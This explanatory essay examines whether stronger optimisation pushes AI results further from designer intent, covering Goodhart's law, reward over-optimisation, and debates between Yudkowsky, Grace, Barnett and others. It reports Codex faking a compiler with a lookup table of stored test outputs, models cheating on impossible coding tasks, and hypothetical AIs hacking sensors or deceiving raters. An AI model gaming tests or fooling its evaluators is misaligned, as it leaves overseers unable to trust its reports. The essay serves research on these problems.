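# Does stronger optimisation carry results further from what designers intended?

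## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users want. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some goal. A recurring claim in the field is that the harder a system optimises a stated goal, the further its results fall from what its designers wanted, and that stating a goal well enough therefore gets harder as systems grow more competent. This matters because developers train, select and test AI systems by scores, and a score is rarely the thing they care about. Researchers disagree about how far the claim holds, partly because words like "optimise" and "competent" cover several different things.

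In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build large programs from scratch, including a compiler for the language C (a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run). The agent had a written description of the compiler and a suite of visible tests. A search procedure called AIDE repeatedly prompted the agent to draft, debug and improve the program, building each time on the most promising version so far. The researchers kept back a second suite of tests, which combined the features in the visible tests the way real programs do and checked only for behaviour the description already required.

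In one run the agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run it wrote a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing. Codex had run the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the correct outputs in a table. The new program recognised each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

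Such blatant fraud was rare. Far more often, the agents wrote programs that handled each feature separately but broke when the features had to work together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

### Intent and its stand-ins

The developers' *intent* was a working C compiler. Intent means what designers or users want, whether or not they have stated it. A *specification* is whatever stands in for intent in practice. It can be a written instruction, a test suite, a reward function (a rule that awards a system points during training) or a trained network. A *proxy* is a specification in the form of a measurable quantity, which someone optimises in place of intent. In this case it was the share of visible tests passed. The compiler run also had a better specification, a written description that asked for a real compiler. The lookup table plainly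 violated that description, but the search ranked candidates by test score alone.

When nobody can write a rule for the score, developers often train a network to produce it. Such a *scoring model* might be an image classifier that rates how strongly a picture resembles a cat, a discriminator that learns to tell real images from generated ones, or a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes a careful human reader, so developers train a model on human preferences and optimise for its predictions instead.

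*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. *Specification gaming*, a term Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use in their title, is when a system scores well on a specification by means its designers did not want. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking* when the specification is a reward, though Zhao and colleagues also use that term when the specification is a test suite.

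The economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. People now usually quote *Goodhart's law* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage is useful but vague, because it doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure makes a measure fail or how bad the failure will be.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a proxy affects the intended quality. They used one large reward model in place of a human judge and called its score the "gold" score. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against these proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Over-optimisation* is that later stage, in which the proxy score still rises but the intended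 quality falls. Before that stage, optimising an imperfect proxy improves the intended quality.

Nobody can measure human intent directly, so most experiments on this subject have to rely on a better measure that the researchers withhold from the optimiser, such as the gold score or a hidden test suite. These measures are still not the same as intent. Zhao and colleagues warn that a program with no gap between its two test scores may still be wrong in ways that neither suite covers.

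### Two claims that can come apart

The word "therefore" in the usual statement joins two claims that need separate evidence. The *divergence claim* is that, with the specification held fixed, more optimisation pressure produces results further from what the designers intended. The *difficulty claim* is that a more competent optimiser needs a more precise specification to produce acceptable results.

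Divergence has to mean that results get worse as optimisation gets stronger, not merely that they fall short of what the proxy indicates. A proxy can overstate every gain while the real quality keeps improving. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a mathematical paper, shows that whether real quality improves can depend on how common very large errors in the proxy are.

Gao and colleagues found divergence without growing difficulty. Past a certain point, more optimisation against a fixed reward model lowered the gold score. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger model wrote better answers and did not need a more accurate reward model. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a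 trend, but they are enough to show that the second claim does not follow automatically from the first.

In the reverse case, the difficulty claim holds but pressure makes no difference. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete every file whose name ends in ".tmp", meaning to clear out leftovers. The instruction is good enough on one employee's laptop but disastrous on the company's servers, where a live database keeps its data in such files. An agent with wider access therefore needs a more exact instruction. More pressure doesn't add to the damage, because any plan that deletes the files gets the maximum score, and the best of a thousand such plans does the same damage as the first.

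The difficulty claim describes a practical problem for people who maintain tests for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software repairs, cites an argument that flaws in tests often surface only once agents are strong enough to reach them. The same tests can therefore be adequate for ranking weak agents but not strong ones, and maintainers have to keep repairing a benchmark even after agents have nearly mastered it.

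### What "more competent" can mean

A more competent optimiser may have more of any of three abilities, and they need not push in the same direction.

*Search power* is the ability to find high scores. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. A weaker learner might never have found the flip. But the same ability, applied to a goal that the designers had stated correctly, produced Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. More search power produces more of whatever the specification rewards, so its effect depends on how good the specification is.

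*Understanding* is the ability to infer intent from an imperfect statement of it. A human assistant doesn't need to be told that the red block should stay the right way up. A system that can fill in such gaps should need a less exact specification, which is the opposite of what the difficulty claim predicts. But a system may infer what someone wants and still not act on it. Codex wrote the lookup table even though it had a full description of a compiler to work from.

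*Reach* is the range of actions available to a system. More reach means more ways to satisfy a specification, including ways the designer never thought of. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-routing system whose designers assumed that the road network's software had no security holes. An agent that can only suggest routes cannot violate that assumption, but one with access to the software might. With enough reach, a system could alter the computer that stores its own reward. More reach can also help, because an agent without the right tools may have no legitimate way to do the job.

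Using a single word for all of this can make compatible results look contradictory, as two benchmarks show. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest kept some gap. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that only cheating could pass them, and stronger models generally cheated more. In the compiler experiment an honest solution existed, and a model that understood the task better could get closer to building it. On the impossible tasks, better understanding could not produce an honest pass, so extra ability could raise the score only by helping the model cheat.

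### Measuring pressure with best-of-n

The simplest way to vary optimisation pressure by a known amount is *best-of-n selection*, which draws n outputs from a model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. At n = 1 there is no selection, so the results follow the *base distribution*, which is the distribution of the model's outputs before any optimisation for a score.

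Researchers measure how far selection has moved the results using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each output, they divide its probability in the optimised distribution by its probability in the base distribution and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over outputs drawn from the optimised distribution, and it is measured in nats. For example, if a process accepts only the best tenth of a model's outputs, and accepts all of those equally, its KL divergence from the base is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

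Best-of-n is slightly gentler than keeping only the top 1/n of outputs, because even the best of ten draws can be mediocre. The standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible output can be given a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners gives ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n.

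| n (outputs drawn) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The number of draws needed to add this kind of pressure grows quickly. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about four nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning (training that adjusts the model step by step towards higher reward) typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

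Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound, although much of the literature had assumed it was exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if selection returns the good output every time, the result is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, from the base, while the formula's value increases without limit as n grows. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws, as with long texts. It also assumes that the draws are independent. AIDE's successive compilers were developed from one another, so counting them does not give the pressure in nats.

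A nat also doesn't mean the same thing under every method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in scores, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. It does work for comparing different amounts of optimisation by the same method.

### Optimisation in training and at run time

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, whereas training changes it by searching through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. In its plainest example, a designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that keeps water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The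 paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through plans or outputs for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. It calls the training process the base optimiser, and a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimiser.

The distinction matters because the two searches can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" both earn full reward in these mazes, so the agent could learn either objective. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently go to a red object instead of a door. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the trained system's own objective match the training objective. The divergence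 and difficulty claims are mostly about outer alignment, but a bad result alone does not show which of the two failed.

Modern coding agents involve several layers of optimisation at once. Training had shaped Codex before Zhao and colleagues ran it, and they did no further training. At run time, Codex experimented and revised its code, and AIDE selected among the results. The final choice of the lookup table over the real compiler was therefore run-time optimisation by AIDE's outer search, though earlier training may have made Codex likely to write such a table.

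There are three competing views of what to expect as these systems improve. Krakovna and colleagues hold that correct specification can matter more as algorithms get better, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the stronger claim that leaving a single component out of a statement of human values could ruin the outcome. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that systems which learn their goals from examples may make only small, tolerable errors, much as face generators seldom leave out the nose. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), joined by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) in *The Hot Mess of AI*, suspects that when capable systems fail on hard tasks, the failures will be largely erratic rather than the result of consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

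## The view that specifying goals gets harder as optimisers improve

Yudkowsky's standard illustration of the difficulty claim, from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), uses an imaginary device instead of an AI. The device, called an Outcome Pump, keeps resetting time until an outcome its user has specified occurs. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building with his mother inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he gives it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

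"Get my mother out" sounds like a safe request because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. But the request only specifies her distance from the building, and the man also wants her alive. Asking for her to survive wouldn't be enough either, because he also cares whether the rescue burns or traumatises her. He would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but probably not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a complete description of human judgement would be finite, but he doesn't expect it to be short.

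A crude wish that is good enough when the pump optimises weakly can be lethal when it optimises strongly. The final probability of an outcome is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the pump lets it stand. Suppose that firefighters would ordinarily save the mother one time in ten, and that an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump favours it over the firefighters by more than 100,000 to one. If the pump treated 100 metres as only five times better than 20 metres, the firefighters would almost always save her.

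### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A specification leaves out something people care about, or gives it the wrong weight.
2. A weak optimiser mostly considers familiar options, where the mistake does little harm.
3. A stronger optimiser finds options that score higher by sacrificing what the specification left out.
4. When designers patch the gap, the optimiser moves to the best option that the patch doesn't cover.

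The first three steps lead to the divergence claim, and the fourth adds the difficulty claim.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), which Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Yudkowsky defends the first step. He argues that human values have several dimensions, and that for some of them, losing that one alone could make the future worthless. For instance, a future designed without regard for boredom might consist of a single perfect experience, repeated forever.

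People tend not to see such outcomes coming. *Unforeseen maximum*, a page on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky set out much of this case, suggests that this is because people search for normal, good options and overlook ones they would rate very low. Experience with weak systems may not correct this mistake. A system whose goal is to produce smiles may at first have no better method than making people happy, so its developers will think that it works. The good behaviour of today's systems is therefore hard to use as evidence against the argument, though it cannot count as evidence for it either.

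Yudkowsky uses the term *edge instantiation* for the tendency of the highest-scoring option to become a weird extreme as the optimiser gets stronger. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, to train AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. For a fixed amount of matter, halving the size of each face doubles the number, so a system scored on the number of faces will make them as small as possible. Edge instantiation is a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, in which a system satisfies its goal in a way that violates the intentions behind it.

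The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more general reason to expect extremes. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, he writes, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." Carlsmith thinks this explanation "really doesn't cut it", and it does need another premise, because optimisation doesn't push a variable to an extreme if changing it has no effect on the score. Changing it has to raise the score, as shrinking the faces does, or as restricting people's freedom might if the score measured their safety. Such trade-offs are common when resources are limited, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have proved a theorem about incomplete goals in that setting.

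Even random errors can have a similar effect. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the bad actions is usually overestimated by a lot. With only one action of each kind, they would choose the bad one less than four times in ten. Going from two options to ten therefore raises the average loss from about $1.50 to about $17, even though every estimate is right on average.

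Stronger search doesn't always carry results further from what designers intended. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which it does. If the proxy and the true value have a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy score is also the best way to get a high true value. How badly a stronger search goes wrong depends on the kind of errors in the specification.

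### Why patches might keep failing

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it plans to invent a new one. After later patches, it considers paying humans to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems fixed. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

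Each new plan resembles the last because whatever made the last plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. The pattern requires a system that searches for ways to reach an outcome, a world too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, and an outcome that nobody can define exactly. A designer who wanted a program to avoid the centre square in noughts and crosses could check every other square for loopholes. Nobody could check every position in chess, but nobody has to, because the rules define checkmate exactly. The argument therefore has little force for goals like winning at chess, but a lot for hard-to-define goals like making people happy.

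Designers might try setting a more limited goal. Suppose a system gets full marks if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water, and nothing extra for more. Arbital points out that it could still build copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron, because that might raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The ".tmp" instruction escaped this problem because success was certain. When success is uncertain, a system that maximises its expected score can always gain by making success more likely.

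Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, largely agreed with this reasoning in a comment on Arbital's page, but took the problem as a reason to look for designs that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. He thought a system that maximises a stated goal minus a list of penalties was so plainly doomed that he didn't expect anyone to build one. The reply to him was that the alternative designs would probably turn out to maximise something at some stage once someone filled in the details. The disagreement was mainly about what kind of system developers will build.

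### Judging results and training goals

Developers could have many careful people judge the results instead of writing the goal down or using a scoring model. Some researchers expect that optimising hard for these raters' approval would still end badly, because judging the state of the world is difficult and a system can make things look good while hiding what is wrong. Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is no easier, since nobody can reliably predict all its consequences. To get real success on a difficult task, developers have to make fooling the raters at least as hard as doing the task.

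How much this matters depends on how hard the results are to check. An optimiser has little opportunity to fake a mathematical proof that software can verify, but plenty to fake the success of an economic policy whose effects take decades. The difficulty of checking also weakens Grace's comparison with face generators. People can see at a glance whether a picture looks like a face, but they have no comparable test for whether a long series of actions has left the world better off.

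The comparison is also weak on rare errors, because good average accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the worst errors do. If a face generator produces one monstrous face in a million, nobody is hurt, and its developers can use the failure to improve it. When a system makes decisions with very high stakes, there may be no chance to correct it after a failure. Even a million independent trials without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a million. At that rate, an agent that made a billion decisions would fail about 3,000 times.

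As a system's reach grows, each error can do more damage, so the tolerable error rate falls even if the system's search power stays the same. Like the ".tmp" example, this supports the claim that specifying goals gets harder, but not the claim that stronger optimisation carries results further from what designers intended.

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that training is also a very imprecise way to give a system a goal. Training gives feedback only on behaviour, so, as in the maze with red doors, it leaves open which of several goals a system has learned. Their argument is about future AI that could carry out scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, though they stress that the views are their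 own.

Suppose trainers punish a puzzle-solving system whenever it cheats by hacking the program that checks its solutions. The training might only give it the false belief that cheating doesn't work, and it could then start cheating once it learned more about the world. Similarly, a chess program might be trained to keep its bishops far apart, but a deeper search for winning moves could override that habit. In both examples, the good behaviour disappears *because* the system gets better at understanding the world or searching for moves.

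Most of these are failures of inner alignment, so stating the goal better might not prevent them. They are also thought experiments, and Barnett and Gillen say that their report probably contains mistakes, some of which could change its conclusions. They argue partly that the goals developers intend are a small subset of those a system could end up with. This is weak evidence on its own, because training may strongly favour some goals over others, however many are possible. Barnett and Gillen accept that simpler goals should be easier to instil, and that what counts as simple depends on the training method.

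### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Yudkowsky accepts that a system clever enough to find these strange options should also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted them. In a note he added to his essay in May 2024, he rejects the reading that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand or predict. His point is about how much developers have to put into a system to make it *want* the right things. A system might know human values thoroughly and still not be motivated by them, just as people can understand that evolution favoured having many surviving children and still use contraception.

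Yudkowsky argues that a system's goals wouldn't improve along with its knowledge. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. A system that mispredicts the world gets worse results, which gives it reason to revise its beliefs. A wrong goal that fitted the system's training isn't corrected this way, because the goal itself determines what counts as a good result. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the first artificial minds will be a mess of conflicting tendencies, and that what they end up pursuing will depend on how they happen to resolve those conflicts.

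The obvious remedy is to make the system treat its goals as a provisional estimate of human values and improve that estimate as it learns. Arbital argues that developers would still have to define what the system is estimating. Learning brings the estimate closer to that definition but does not close any gap between the definition and what people value.

Suppose developers define human values as some fact about human brains. While the system has little data on brains, it uses people's behaviour as evidence of their values, so it stops when they shout "stop!" Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by the developers' definition, people most want heroin. Their shouting then gives it no new evidence, so its better understanding of brains has removed the safeguard that its uncertainty provided.

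The distinction between knowing what designers meant and caring about it answers the objection that a superintelligence would never misread its instructions so stupidly. Evidence about learning still matters, because Arbital also predicts that examples labelled by humans would be unlikely to teach a system everything people mean by a bad outcome. If systems do learn that concept well, developers will have a much better target to train towards, though they will still have to make the system act on it.

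### Would other people's values be ruinous too?

Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to some of this case, examines what it implies about humans. In the version he considers, two sets of values agree about familiar options but diverge in the vastly larger space that extreme optimisation searches, so the best possible outcome by one set is no better than a random outcome by the other. The argument doesn't specify how large the initial difference has to be, so he asks why the differences between people's values wouldn't be ruinous as well.

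Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with an ideal experience on repeat or a blissful life in a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a future that has lost its value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and a negative utilitarian would leave it empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people shouldn't trust even their future selves, because reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't attribute that conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he expects that a great many humans would use such power far better than an AI that only wanted paperclips.

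One reply is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that people's selfish desires would eventually be fully satisfied, and more generous ones would then guide how they used the rest of their power. But if human desires can be fully satisfied, perhaps developers could build AIs whose desires can be too.

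Carlsmith himself puts more weight on the balance of power. Societies have never depended on everyone having identical values, because laws and rival interests prevent any one person from optimising the whole world. The danger therefore comes partly from unchecked power, whoever holds it. This isn't very reassuring about AI, because AI might upset that balance, and people could fare as badly under several AIs indifferent to them as under one.

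A commenter on Arbital's page offers a more direct reply, presented as speculation. Two friends may have learned much the same concepts and simply give them different importance, whereas an AI's concepts might fail where no human's would. Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter.

Suppose Ann gives health a weight of 60% and freedom 40%, while Ben does the reverse, and one of them must divide a fixed budget between health and freedom. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, each would spend everything on their favourite, so Ben's plan would leave Ann with no health. If instead each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, Ann would split the budget 60–40 and Ben 40–60. Ben's plan would then be only as bad for Ann as keeping her own split with about 8% less to spend. An optimiser that had never learned to value health would spend nothing on it in either case. Diminishing returns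 therefore make Ben's different weights tolerable to Ann, but they don't protect her from a powerful optimiser that lacks one of her values.

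## The view that more capable systems make intent easier to specify

The disasters in Yudkowsky's stories begin when someone writes down a goal and leaves something out. Today's AI systems learn most of what they know about human preferences from data, and critics of his view expect learned goals to fail less badly than written ones. Some also expect that a system which understands people better will need less explanation of what they want.

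### How close is close enough?

Grace thinks Yudkowsky's examples show only that setting a whole component of human values to zero would ruin the outcome. A person listing their values from memory might well forget to include boredom. A system that had learned from many examples would be more likely to give boredom slightly too little weight, and it isn't obvious that this would ruin anything.

Grace uses d for the distance between the goals a system learns and the human values its developers meant to teach it. If some distances above zero are safe, showing that d will never be exactly zero doesn't show that disaster follows. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different conclusions by reflecting on their values twice. Letting an AI whose values fell within that spread decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting some other human decide it. Society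 also copes with people whose values are much worse, because behaving terribly is usually against their interests, though Grace expects incentives to work less well on advanced AIs.

She also thinks d may be small. If people also learn their values from examples, AI training might produce errors about as large as the ordinary differences between people, and developers could shrink them with more data. Her main exception is a mesa-optimiser that only pretends to share its trainers' goals, in which case d could be any size. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a related worry from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that training will produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happened to earn reward. The essay grants that this worry has force but finds it less alarming than they do.

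This view opposes the difficulty claim. If the distance d between learned and intended goals shrinks faster than the tolerable distance as learners improve, acceptable goals become easier to specify. Grace challenges pessimists to describe a goal close enough to human values that a system might have it after a lot of training, but still disastrous. Would it be disastrous for an AI to value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy?

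Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. Suppose a learned score U′ is never more than ε away from the true value U. Let a be the outcome with the highest true value, and b the outcome with the highest learned score. Then

U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher learned score than b. An optimiser that picks b therefore loses at most 2ε, however many outcomes it searches. With errors of this kind, stronger optimisation could still carry results further from what designers intended, but even unlimited optimisation would be safe.

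However, training doesn't guarantee such a limit. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that hacks all the sensors people use to observe the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model trained on human approval might be almost perfect in normal situations and still give this one a high score.

Suppose true values run from 0 to 100, and the learned score is within one point of the true value in all but one situation in a million. In that one situation, the sensors are hacked and a worthless world scores 100. The average error is still at most about one point. But an optimiser that can bring this situation about will choose it over any outcome with intact sensors that scores less than 100, and nearly all the achievable value will be lost.

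This answers Grace's challenge. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because people fooled by the sensors would approve of what they saw. Jenner and Treutlein argue that it would be unsafe to optimise even a perfect prediction of how people would answer every possible comparison. They regard differences between humans as the harmless kind of error, since presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

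In the discussion that followed, a commenter worried more about AI having too few examples to learn human preferences from. One of the two said this had concerned him less because he thought that as models improve, it should get easier to make them produce things people approve of, and developers would be more likely to notice if this failed. He added that he might have dismissed the worry too quickly. His reasoning supports Grace wherever people can judge the results reliably, but not in the sensor case, where people could approve of a result they didn't intend.

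### Asking a language model what people value

When Grace wrote, the idea that AI could learn human values well was still mostly a guess. A year later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had gone a long way towards confirming it.

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and reporting them. A system might understand them perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, which would be no use to its developers. They need a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, called the task of producing one the *value identification problem*. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected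 that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

In the case of the burning building, the man could replace his wish about distance with "an outcome that the language model judges acceptable". The model would reject the exploding gas main and also the fall from the window, without anyone having to think of the fall first. One commenter summarised the argument as the claim that a very short message can now point to roughly human values, and Barnett agreed that this was reasonably accurate. He was disputing the difficulty claim, in particular the idea that complicated values are hard to specify because they are complicated. He wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

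Much of the dispute that followed was about what MIRI's researchers had believed in the past. Yudkowsky objected, as in his 2024 note, that he had never doubted a superintelligence would understand people, but Barnett's essay had already granted this. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected two separate difficulties, writing down the right function and getting an AI to pursue it, and that they now spoke as if only the second had ever mattered.

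Barnett had some good evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The broom floods a room because Mickey Mouse's instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that AI would become so good with language so early. Barnett suspects they assumed that this ability would arrive too late to help with alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

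Barnett seems right that these researchers treated specification as a serious obstacle, and that language models reduced it more than they expected. Yudkowsky is right that they never predicted a superintelligence that would fail to understand what people want. But Barnett himself says their current arguments matter far more than their past ones. A year later, he admitted that his careless wording had led people to misread him. He then restated his point without relying on the researchers' past writing, saying that older thought experiments imagined systems that rigidly followed a flawed goal to its extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

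Yudkowsky's more substantial reply is that reporting human values was always the easy part. He compares it to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. A working machine might use them, but the lack of them isn't why nobody can build one. Another critic pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a very short specification, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. That phone comparison is a bit unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and use the same information.

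An objection also bears directly on the difficulty claim. Human feedback trained GPT-4 to give answers that people would approve of in fairly ordinary situations. A function that judges outcomes about this well might be good enough for everyday requests but not for a search far more powerful than any human's, which could find the outcomes the function misjudges. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky's essay required only the judgements the man himself would make. But the man has never had to judge millions of strange plans selected for winning his approval. Language models have made a specification of roughly human quality much easier to obtain, but they haven't settled how good a specification a stronger optimiser needs.

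### Specifications in ordinary English

AI companies now write specifications that depend on the model's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) and OpenAI's Model Spec (2024, revised several times since) describe in ordinary English how each company wants its models to behave. Both contain some firm rules, such as a ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. The Model Spec also ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's override those of businesses using its models, which in turn override those of ordinary users.

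Both documents rely on the model's judgement. They use words like "harm" without defining them precisely enough for an ordinary computer program to apply. The model must also weigh conflicting considerations and work out what someone wants from a short request. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing fixed rules, and hopes the reasons will guide Claude in cases nobody anticipated.

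An instruction to avoid side effects that the user wouldn't want is nearly useless to a system that can't predict side effects, but the same instruction becomes more useful as the system gets better at predicting them. The company that told an agent to delete every ".tmp" file could instead have asked it to clear out leftovers. An agent that recognised a live database would leave its files alone, so the same instruction would be safe on the laptop and on the servers. The agent's greater reach still gives it more ways to do damage, but the company doesn't have to list them if the agent understands what to avoid.

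Whether this refutes the difficulty claim depends on what counts as the specification. If it is only the written text, the text can be less precise when the system is more capable. If it also includes the model's interpretation, the precision required may still rise with the system's reach, but the model supplies the extra precision.

Writing goals in English can also make mistakes easier to spot. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an essay by two philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, discusses systems that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals as readable text. It argues that people can predict such a system much as they predict each other, from what it wants and believes. This is reassuring only if the stored goals control what the system does.

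The same condition applies to a constitution. Publishing one doesn't make a model follow it (Codex had a written description too), so developers have to train the model, usually by rewarding answers that fit the document. If another language model grades those answers, training can again over-optimise the scores.

### Does anything have to maximise the score?

Most of the objections so far assume that some powerful search will look for mistakes in the evaluation. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that developers don't have to build systems that search for these mistakes.

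Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they design it to choose whichever plan an extremely intelligent person would expect to produce the most diamonds. Even if training gives the AI exactly this objective, it aims to maximise the person's estimate rather than the number of diamonds, and the plan with the highest estimate might be one that deceives the person. Turner considers it hopeless to look for an evaluation that can withstand a search for the highest-scoring plan, but also "unnecessary", because the problem comes from designing an agent to maximise an evaluation.

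He proposes instead using rewards to shape an agent that values diamonds themselves. If this agent thought of a way to trick its evaluator, it would predict that the trick would produce no extra diamonds, so it would not pursue it. The rewards would have to be right only in the situations the agent met during training, rather than for every conceivable plan, and only until the agent could steer its own further training.

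The agent's values wouldn't have to be sound in every situation either. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home with his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will stay away from it and try to change. Similarly, an agent might avoid situations where it would act against most of its values.

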